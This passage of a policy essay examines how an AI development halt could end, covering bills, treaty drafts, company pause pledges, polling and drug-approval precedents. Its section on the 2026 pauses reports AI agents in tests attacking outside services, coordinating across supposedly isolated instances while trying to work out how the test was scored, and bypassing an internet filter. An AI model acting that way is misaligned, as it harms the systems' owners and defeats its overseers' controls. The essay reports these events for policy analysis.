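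But evidence may not produce agreement. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks discussing each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' stayed near 0.1 percent. By the end, participants understood the other side's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding can't explain most of the gap. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but even the best one they found would have closed only a small part of the gap.

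A determined minority could therefore block the consensus. If 90 percent of experts must agree, slightly more than 10 percent can prevent it. In the AI Impacts survey, 9 percent said they would be most optimistic if AI progressed much more slowly over the next five years. If most of them refused to agree whatever the evidence, they would need few allies. A lower threshold would make a veto harder, but the prohibition could then end while a quarter or a third of the experts still expected a disaster. A company that stood to earn billions from the decision would also have a strong reason to fund scientists who agreed with it.

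### The poll behind "64 against 5"

FLI published a survey of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned them online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and reports a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It described "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. FLI reports in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that 64 percent wanted either no development at all or none before somebody has proved that people can control it and make it safe, and that 5 percent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

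The table separates the groups behind these figures. The 34 and 11 percent shares were calculated by subtraction, and about 4 percent of respondents fit none of the rows.

| Opinion on superhuman AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | 11% |
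| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |

The comparison of 64 percent to 5 percent leaves out people who would let companies continue as usual. Including them raises support for development under present conditions to 16 percent, still only a quarter of the share opposed.

The table also allows a rough estimate of public support if scientists did reach a consensus. If everyone acted on their answer, the 34 percent who wanted confirmation first would join the 16 percent who already supported development, so 50 percent would be in favour and 30 percent opposed. The rest could go either way. Support from half the country may not count as "strong public buy-in", so the prohibition might continue even after nearly every scientist considered the project safe.

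In a separate question, 64 percent supported an "immediate pause" until safety is proven, and 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. At least 37 percent must have supported both, although a country can't pause development and continue it slowly at the same time. Many respondents were probably expressing a general wish for caution. Before asking about superhuman AI, the firm also told them that many researchers think it could follow human-level systems within months or even weeks, which may have made them more worried.

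Later polls also show a wish for caution, but support for a complete stop looks weaker. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey in which 64 percent of American adults chose "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". According to the headline of a September CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, the public wants to slow development but not stop it. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found slightly less support for a pause than other pollsters had, and thought its more neutral wording might be the reason.

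Most polls on the subject are American. In a November 2026 survey of 1,800 Russians, reported by Komsomolskaya Pravda, 59 percent considered fears that AI may escape human control "rather justified" and 31 percent "rather exaggerated". The question was about the danger, and people who see a danger may still want their own country to go ahead, for instance because they fear a foreign rival more.

Pollsters can't find out today whether people will accept a future system whose benefits, price and owner nobody knows. They also can't say whose opinion should count. If the Statement on Superintelligence requires buy-in from each of ten countries, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of giving it, the chance that all ten will is about 11 percent.

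### Votes, parliaments and citizens' assemblies

A reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the statement's two criteria. Most technologies spread without a vote because people could choose whether to buy them. Nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that escaped control, which is a good reason to seek public consent in advance. But governments would need a way to record that consent.

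A referendum gives a clear result and a strong claim to legitimacy. But it reduces a complicated choice to yes or no, often after an expensive campaign, and voters can't attach conditions or easily reverse their decision when the evidence changes.

Parliaments can do both, and they can question witnesses. However, voters choose their representatives for many reasons besides AI, so a parliamentary majority may be poor evidence of consent to superintelligence. Elected leaders can also ignore majority opinion on issues like this. President Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown, although Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent of Americans disapprove of how he handles AI.

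A citizens' assembly consists of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear experts and deliberate over several weekends. Selection by lot matters because people who volunteer may hold unusual opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI was around 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among researchers in 2023. The main weaknesses of an assembly are that it is small, nobody elected it, and its organisers choose the experts.

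Ireland combined all three methods to decide on abortion. Its assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country change its constitutional ban, a parliamentary committee examined the proposals, and two-thirds of voters approved the change in 2018. A similar sequence could test public buy-in for superintelligence within one country, if the government first decided what majority counts as "strong".

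### Edited babies

Scientists have already tried a very similar pair of conditions on genome editing. Tools such as CRISPR cut DNA at a chosen place, which lets biologists change a gene. Changes to a patient's blood cells are not inherited, but a person who grows from an edited embryo may pass the changes on to later generations. The tools sometimes cut in the wrong place, and an edited embryo may contain a mixture of changed and unchanged cells.

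In December 2015, American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. The organisers concluded that clinical use of heritable editing would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They wanted scientists to revisit the question regularly, but they did not define societal consensus or say who would judge whether it existed.

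In 2017, a committee of the American academies dropped the requirement for broad societal consensus. It concluded that clinical trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict rules and with continuing public participation.

In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Neither of the summit's conditions was met. The girls also did not need the procedure, because fertility doctors have simpler ways to keep a father's HIV from infecting his child. The summit's statement had no legal force and did not stop him, but it gave other scientists a shared standard for condemning him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

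The second summit opened in Hong Kong within days of his announcement. Its organisers called his work irresponsible, but also said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. The following March, 18 scientists and ethicists, including CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called in the journal Nature for a moratorium of perhaps five years. Under their plan, each country could then decide for itself, provided it had consulted others and established broad societal consensus at home. Governments never adopted the plan. At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers declared that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time", because it did not meet safety standards, rules for its use were not in place and the public debate was still going on.

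In May 2025, three professional organisations for cell and gene therapy proposed a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. The same year, at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans to research embryo editing. They can't lawfully start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States, because Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such trials since 2015 and renewed the ban for the 2026 budget year. A 2020 review of policies in 96 countries found that 75 prohibited heritable editing and none explicitly permitted it.

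The consensus condition mostly postponed the decision, though national laws caused more of the delay. Safety concerns alone would have justified the same answer at every summit, so the organisers never had to determine whether society agreed. After more than a decade, there is still no accepted way to do so. The difficult case will come when a laboratory can edit embryos safely and a large minority still objects.

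Postponement also meant giving up fairly little. Doctors could continue to develop treatments whose effects are not inherited, and in 2023 Britain approved the first CRISPR therapy, for two inherited blood disorders. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already screen their embryos instead of editing them. AI companies that had to stop training their most capable models would have much more to lose from an undefined condition for ending the halt, and much more money to fight it.

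## When an institution decides that the halt may end

Bills and treaty drafts mostly rely on procedural conditions, partly because a company that resumes training needs to know whether it is committing a crime. The halt then ends on a definite day, but whether AI is any safer by then depends on how closely the institution's decision matches the facts.

### The data centre bill

In March 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill for a moratorium on new data centres, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, his office backed the bill with statements from AI executives who would support a slowdown if others slowed down too. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, would stop construction and upgrades but leave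 existing centres running, so a company could go on training larger models with the computers it already had.

The bill's findings quote the Statement on Superintelligence, including its demand for scientific consensus, but its lifting condition is quite different. Building may resume once Congress has passed one or more laws that "ensure" the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are "safe and effective", a phrase from American drug law, and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity.
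- Workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent job losses due to AI and spread the companies' wealth.
- New data centres don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and the communities affected can reject them.

One of these laws must also expressly end the moratorium. Without that requirement, a builder might have to persuade a judge that a statute actually ensures AI displaces no workers, which no statute could do. The requirement lets Congress settle the matter by declaring the moratorium over.

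The list does not bind later Congresses, which could repeal the moratorium in a single sentence without creating any approval system. Legally, lifting the moratorium takes only another act of Congress, but most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. So 41 senators, far too few to pass the moratorium, could keep it in force for years.

Even if Congress followed the list, construction could resume before officials had examined any AI product, because a law setting up the approval system would be enough to allow it. Letting construction resume first makes some sense, since an empty building is harmless and takes a long time to equip. But approval before release comes too late for a model that causes harm during training or internal testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

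S. 4214 has no sunset clause, a provision that ends a measure on a set date unless legislators renew it. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports on the data centres' finances, water, energy, emissions, noise and wages. These reports would help Congress judge the environmental and labour conditions, but they would not have to cover what AI models can do.

### A pause with an end and a ban without one

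Six months later, Sanders tried a more direct approach. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House of Representatives, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced AI. The sponsors' section-by-section summary defines this other advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. PauseAI uses the same figure for one of its thresholds.

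The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

This pause, too, could end before any system is shown to be safe, because the department only has to publish rules. The harder question of whether a particular system is safe comes up later, when companies apply for approval. How hard approval is to get depends on rules that nobody has written yet. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, an advisory board of AI experts would give the department independent advice. That role does not amount to a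 veto, and the summary gives no deadline for the department to start work.

"Fully staffed" is a strange condition, because few government departments ever fill every post. A president could prolong the pause by leaving senior jobs vacant, and one who opposed it could shorten it by quickly filling them with people who would issue brief, lenient rules. President Trump, for example, told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. An election could therefore change the length of the pause more than any research result.

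A campaign group could challenge lenient rules in court. American judges normally ask whether officials had the legal power to act, followed the right procedure and gave adequate reasons. They wouldn't decide for themselves whether frontier AI was safe.

The definition of superintelligence changed between the two dates. The later wording comes from the sponsors' 23 September press release, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

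| Element | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Matches or exceeds human performance | Exceeds human performance |
| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Unfinished systems | Included if someone can easily modify them to reach the level | Not mentioned |
| Alternative test | Able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity | Able to destroy or disempower humanity |

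The change can alter which halt applies to a system. For example, officials might divide mental work into 100 domains and find that a model equals people in 40 of them and beats them in another 20. Under the earlier wording, those 60 domains would probably count as a broad range, so the model would be a superintelligence. The ban would then be permanent, and the department would have to supervise the model's destruction. Under the later wording, only the 20 domains in which the model beats people would count, so it would face at most the pause, unless it was powerful enough to disempower humanity. Some models already on sale might have met the earlier definition. Neither wording specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or with the best specialist.

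A model could also fail on a single ability. Roll Call reported that Casar told reporters the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. Anthropic already treats Claude Opus 5.5 as capable of helping with known chemical or biological weapons, so the newest models might stay illegal after the pause ended. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign.

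After the pause, chartered companies could improve their models only until the models beat people in most domains, when the permanent ban would begin. A developer who proved a superintelligence safe to everyone's satisfaction could still face up to 20 years in prison for building it. The Statement on Superintelligence is more lenient because it describes circumstances in which its prohibition might end.

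The bill had poor prospects when Sanders introduced it. Republicans controlled Congress, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* notes that lawmakers had struggled to agree even on much weaker rules.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, presented an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. The non-profit ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police.

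This definition depends on a system's abilities, not its intentions. A system that could defeat the British army would be illegal even if it were provably loyal, while a brilliant system that provably couldn't overcome the authorities would fall outside the definition. In the terms Clymer and colleagues use for safety cases, an inability argument could make a system legal, but a trustworthiness argument could not.

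The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign ControlAI, would make it a crime to develop artificial superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A criminal court would therefore make the first judgment, and the prosecution normally has to prove its case there. If the bill did nothing else, the burden of proof would fall on whoever thinks a system is dangerous, which is the reverse of what campaigners want.

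The draft partly makes up for this by having the court presume that there was a substantial risk of creating a superintelligence if a developer's work has materially improved an AI system's skill at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or making dangerous technology. The prosecution must still show that the developer ignored the risk or took it unreasonably. A voluntary code of practice is no defence to a charge of intentional development, so a company's private safety policy would not be one either.

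ControlAI's draft has a more careful process for reviewing its lesser restrictions. Ministers must prescribe precautions that stop those four skills from improving. They must also lay a written assessment before Parliament and review it at least every six months. The assessment must explain which threats the precautions address, how each precaution works, why together they give "a reasonable degree of assurance", and why they are no stricter than necessary. It resembles a safety case that the government writes for its own rules. A review could loosen the precautions as knowledge improves, but only Parliament could end the ban on superintelligence, by repealing the law.

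More than 70 members of the two houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, but the government rejected it as the wrong approach, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government was still exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, but bills without government support rarely become law, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

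### Treaty drafts

Some treaty drafts rely on a numerical limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), for example, proposed banning AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. Inspectors can check compliance without a theory of safety, but the limit has to change over time because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted an agreement that would use limits of this kind to maintain a halt until people can develop superintelligence safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues say they think this could take decades. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for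 those above 10^22. Some models in public use already exceed the higher limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times as much computation to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones above the limit.

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement, so that it can respond quickly, and they allow for changes to the limits after it takes effect. The halt could therefore end gradually. The council might raise the upper limit to 10^25 after a breakthrough in alignment research and to 10^26 a few years later, checking the results each time. The two governments might also raise it because of weak economies or pressure from their militaries.

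Scher and colleagues reject licensing as an alternative to a halt because nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI with human values. This is a strong argument against licensing such systems today, but it also applies to the council, which would need a test that doesn't exist yet before it could properly lift the halt.

The draft also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues want these restrictions to be as narrow as possible. Some safety research could also make models more capable. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and possibly a more capable one. If inspectors ban too much of this work, the halt will delay the knowledge needed to end it.

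Otto Barten, director of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in Time magazine in November 2024. Its signatories, including at least the United States and China, would let training continue at first, but would promise to halt potentially unsafe training once public AI safety institutes determined that AI had come too close to escaping human control. In a longer version from 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Barten describe audits of models, security and company management above a computation threshold. The institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable.

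A halt would shift the burden of proof to developers. Training continues until the institutes raise the alarm, so before then a lack of evidence favours developers. During a halt, a developer would have to show a regulator that the risk of losing control of its model was low enough. Barten suggested, for example, a limit of 0.002 percent a year, or about 0.1 percent over 50 years. With a figure like this, developers would know what standard they had to meet, which they would not with PauseAI's "guaranteed". But they could not show that they had met it until someone could calculate a trustworthy Compton constant.

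The next table compares the texts. In the two rows marked "repeal", no finding about safety would end the halt.

| Text | Who can end the halt | On what evidence | Review or end date | Could it end with safety unshown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4214 | Congress | None about any AI system | None; quarterly reports on data centres | Yes |
| Sanders-Casar pause | The new department | None about any AI system; staff and rules are in place | No deadline in the one-page summary | Yes |
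| Sanders-Casar ban | Congress, by repeal | None specified | Permanent | Yes, by repeal |
| Sobel bill (ControlAI's draft) | Parliament, by repeal | None specified | Review of precautions every six months | Yes, by repeal |
| MIRI draft | United States and China | That superintelligence can be developed safely | No fixed end; limits can change | Yes, if both governments raise the limits |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Public safety institutes or a regulator | Audits and model tests; perhaps a numerical risk limit | Depends on the findings | Only if the officials are wrong or ignore the limit |

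### Promises that companies judge themselves

AI companies have also promised to stop under certain conditions. In 2023, Anthropic said that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its technology outpaced its safeguards. Meta and OpenAI later made similar promises, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* notes. The condition for resuming work is substantive, since the safeguards must be adequate. But each company defined "adequate" for itself and decided whether its safeguards met that definition.

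Anthropic changed its promise without ever declaring this condition impossible to meet. A new version of its policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

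The danger of handing the lead to a reckless rival is a respectable reason for this change. But under the new policy, a pause depends on how fast competitors are moving as well as on how dangerous the model is. If two companies under such a rule were level, neither would have a significant lead, so neither would have to pause, even though companies are most tempted to rush their safety work in a close race. Anthropic also estimates its own lead, and it may know little about its competitors' unreleased work.

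A legislature can abandon a commitment too, as the discussion of S. 4214 showed, but only by a public vote, which opponents can anticipate and try to defeat. A company can rewrite its policy in private and announce the result.

### The pauses of 2026

The newsletter Transformer headlined its coverage of Anthropic's change of policy "The end of voluntary pauses". Within six months, Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their training.

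The cause was a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI later acknowledged that its system had also accessed four other public services.

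This prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Mondaq reports that Anthropic found its models had broken into three organisations' systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the models connected to the internet. Meta disclosed a similar break-in, which it also blamed on a badly configured test.

OpenAI then paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had published their investigations into what the agents had done in July. Such evidence is useful for deciding whether to restart, but OpenAI made the decision.

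On 1 September, OpenAI placed its new model, GPT-6 Astra, at the "Critical" level of cyber risk, the highest on the company's own scale. It began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level unless safeguards were in place, and it judged that they were. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. Its judgment may well have been right, but OpenAI had itself measured the danger, designed the safeguards and decided that they were good enough to sell the product.

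Anthropic reported its own pause on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had stopped external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, had not used its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks. On 1 September it released Claude Fable 5.1, although the incidents had led it to raise its estimate of alignment risk. By 9 September, it had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

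When Sanders's office announced his bill with Casar on 3 September, it complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep their promises. This was somewhat unfair, because two of them had just paused valuable work. But those pauses covered only part of the companies' training and lasted weeks, whereas Sanders and Casar want a pause that the companies can't end themselves.

OpenAI soon stopped again after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI ended that run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. It reported in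 *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

That condition closely resembles FLI's 2023 wording, under which developers should go ahead only once "we are confident". In OpenAI's version, "we" means the company. Its guidelines of 28 September add some discipline by requiring three executives to approve each training run, but all three work for OpenAI. The same day, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The company's judgment of its own models therefore doesn't always favour its sales.

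Anthropic also promised on 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would match the commitment. These evaluators could notice a premature restart much sooner than a journalist could, but they could not prevent one without the power to refuse it.

### Too hard to meet, or too easy to declare met

Conditions for lifting a halt can fail in two opposite ways. They may be impossible to meet, as with a literal guarantee of safety or a law ensuring that AI displaces no workers. Or the party that wants to resume may be able to declare them met, as OpenAI could in August. Legislators who correct only one of these faults can easily produce the other. A company frustrated by an impossible standard will press for an easier one, and a public that has seen a company approve its own restart may demand certainty.

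Requiring several independent approvals is one way to balance the two. Suppose each reviewing body approves a dangerous system 20 percent of the time and a safe one 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The table shows how often each kind of system would be approved.

| Rule | Dangerous system approved | Safe system approved |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 20% | 90% |
| Both of two must agree | 4% | 81% |
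| Two of three must agree | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| All three must agree | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| All ten must agree | About 1 in 10 million | 34.9% |

If ten bodies each had a veto, they would almost never end the halt wrongly, but they would usually reject a safe system too. Requiring approval from two of three bodies would make both errors less likely than relying on one body. It would still let through a tenth of the dangerous systems, which is far too many if one of them could kill everyone.

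The calculation holds only if the bodies' errors are independent. If they are, requiring all three OpenAI executives to sign gives an error rate of 0.8 percent. But if the executives all rely on the same test results, they may make the same mistake, and the rate could be as high as 20 percent. MIRI's council has an advantage here because the American and Chinese governments would have different interests and their own experts. They could still make the same mistake if both relied on a test that models had learned to recognise.

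A refusal is also rarely final. If a single body reviews a dangerous system every six months, with an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly approving it each time, the chance that it approves the system at least once in five years is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. If three independent bodies with the same error rate must all approve, the chance falls to about 8 percent. Real reviewers remember their earlier reasons, so their errors would be less random than this. But a company that can apply as often as it likes still needs only one approval. A legislator could reduce this problem by requiring new evidence with each application, which a developer with a safe system should find easier to supply.

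## Drug approval as a model

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. People who want stricter rules for AI cite the FDA more often than any other model, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). American drug law has put the burden of proof on companies for decades, so there is plenty of evidence about how many products pass and the harm caused by waiting.

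### From objection to approval

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, recounts how a chemist at S.E. Massengill dissolved a common drug for strep throat in diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze, in 1937. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance and shipped 633 crates. More than 100 people died before officials retrieved the rest of the mixture.

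Congress responded with the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. But the FDA had only 60 days to object, and if it did not, the company could start selling.

This rule almost let thalidomide onto the American market. Doctors in Europe prescribed the drug as a sedative and for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations. An American company applied to sell it in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer in charge, had no proof that it was dangerous. She repeatedly restarted the 60 days by declaring the application incomplete, until news of the malformations arrived from Germany. *Certified Safe* counts 17 affected births in the United States. Some of the mothers had received the pills from doctors who were testing them for the company, which the 1938 Act allowed without the FDA's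 permission.

Since Congress amended the law in 1962, the FDA must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, and the company must show that the drug is effective as well as safe. Suppose the agency receives ten applications and has the staff to study only eight before the deadline. With the same evidence about the other two drugs, the 1938 Act would let them go on sale, while the 1962 amendments keep them off the market until the agency has studied them.

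A fixed six-month pause, which is one reading of FLI's 2023 letter, resembles the 1938 Act, while PauseAI's proposal resembles the 1962 amendments.

### What a company has to show

The statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, requires the FDA to refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe. The agency must also refuse if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe", or if it has too little information to tell, so a company that supplies no evidence cannot get approval.

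To prove that a drug is effective, a company needs "substantial evidence". This means adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. The law doesn't require the experts to be certain or the profession to reach a consensus.

The company has to prove its case only for the use on the label. Chemotherapy drugs damage healthy cells, and some patients die of the treatment, but the FDA approves them because untreated cancer is usually worse. It would refuse to approve the same drugs for headaches. In 1998, it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict precautions against pregnancy because the drug was still as dangerous to unborn children as it had been in 1960.

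Sanders's data centre bill borrows the phrase "safe and effective" from drug approval, where it means that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. The FDA never certifies that a drug is harmless, and hardly any drug would be approved if it had to be harmless.

### Ten years of trials

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA the results, a plan for human trials and details of how it makes the drug. It may start the trials 30 days later unless the agency objects, so the law still allows trials without explicit permission. This is reasonable because the early trials expose only a few people to the drug.

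The FDA can stop a trial at any time with a clinical hold, for example if the risk to participants is unreasonable. A clinical hold is a small moratorium with clear rules for ending it. The agency must give its reasons in writing and respond within 30 days if the company asks it to lift the hold.

The table shows the usual path. The times and success rates come from an analysis of the years 2011 to 2020 by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association, and its partners.

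| Stage | What happens | Average time | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people take the drug, mainly to find a safe dose | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for benefits and side effects | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Some 300 to 3,000 patients take part, and researchers usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment | 3.3 years | 58% |
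| Review | FDA staff examine the evidence | 1.3 years | 91% |

These stages take about ten and a half years, and only about 8 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. Even so, the FDA approves around 50 new medicines in a typical year. A demand for proof is therefore not a ban as long as a good candidate can pass, even if most candidates fail.

Monitoring continues after approval. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the rule of three implies that it could still affect up to one patient in 1,000. Rarer problems appear once millions of people take the drug. Doctors and companies report them, and the FDA can withdraw its approval, or the Secretary of Health can suspend it immediately if the hazard is imminent. But the AI Now Institute says the agency has much less influence once a product is on sale, and considers the moment before release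 potentially the most powerful point for regulators to intervene.

### The Delaney Clause

For food, Congress tried a standard much closer to a guarantee of safety. The Delaney Clause of 1958 bars any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. The FDA interprets the milder general standard for additives as a "reasonable certainty of no harm", and *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (Regulation, 1985) points out that this has never meant zero risk.

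When Congress passed the clause, chemists could typically detect a substance in food at around one part per million. Later instruments could detect parts per billion and eventually parts per trillion. One part per trillion is like one drop in 20 Olympic swimming pools. Laboratories began to find carcinogens in food that would have passed earlier tests, so the rule became stricter even though the food was no more dangerous than before.

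Officials looked for ways around it. According to a Michigan State University page, the FDA accepted tiny amounts of potentially carcinogenic impurities if the additive as a whole did not cause cancer. The agency also tried to approve two dyes after calculating cancer risks of at most one in 9 million and one in 19 billion. In 1987, a federal court ruled that the clause covering colourings allowed no exception for such small risks.

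The Environmental Protection Agency could weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks when it set limits for raw crops, but not when processing concentrated the residue, so a pesticide could be legal on grapes but illegal in raisins. In 1992, another court rejected the agency's attempt to exempt four pesticides whose risks it considered trivial (summarised in LexPlug's *Les v. Reilly*). The National Research Council had already warned that the clause could keep out new pesticides with a slight cancer risk while farmers went on using more dangerous old ones.

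Congress relaxed the zero-risk standard when its drawbacks became obvious. In 1977, the FDA wanted to ban the sweetener saccharin because it caused tumours in rats. Many diabetics relied on it, so Congress suspended the ban and kept renewing the suspension. Scientists later found that the tumours arose through a mechanism that doesn't apply to people. In 1996, Congress replaced the zero-risk rule for pesticides with one requiring a reasonable certainty of no harm.

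The Delaney Clause still applies to other additives. According to FDLI's *Food Additive Reform*, the FDA once had to act against several artificial flavours even though its own risk assessments found no danger to public health. In January 2025, the agency cited the clause when it revoked permission for the dye Red No. 3, which had caused cancer in male rats in tests.

PauseAI's condition for public release, that "no dangerous capabilities are present", could develop in the same way. As tests improve, they will find traces of dangerous capabilities in more models, including some that give a criminal no more help than a library. The comparison isn't perfect, since better tests may also reveal serious dangers that earlier ones missed, but an absolute rule would block release in both cases. It could also repeat the problem with old pesticides: if a halt leaves existing models in use, people may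 have to keep working with a less reliable model while a safer successor is held back for lack of a guarantee.

### Too lax or too slow

Thalidomide is the strongest argument for strict approval. Everyone could see the children it harmed, but it is usually impossible to identify the patients who die because a good drug arrives late. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has reason to be too cautious.

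In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the 1962 amendments, and found that the amendments had cut the number by more than half. He found little evidence that they had kept many useless drugs off the market. He concluded that, on balance, the amendments harmed consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines.

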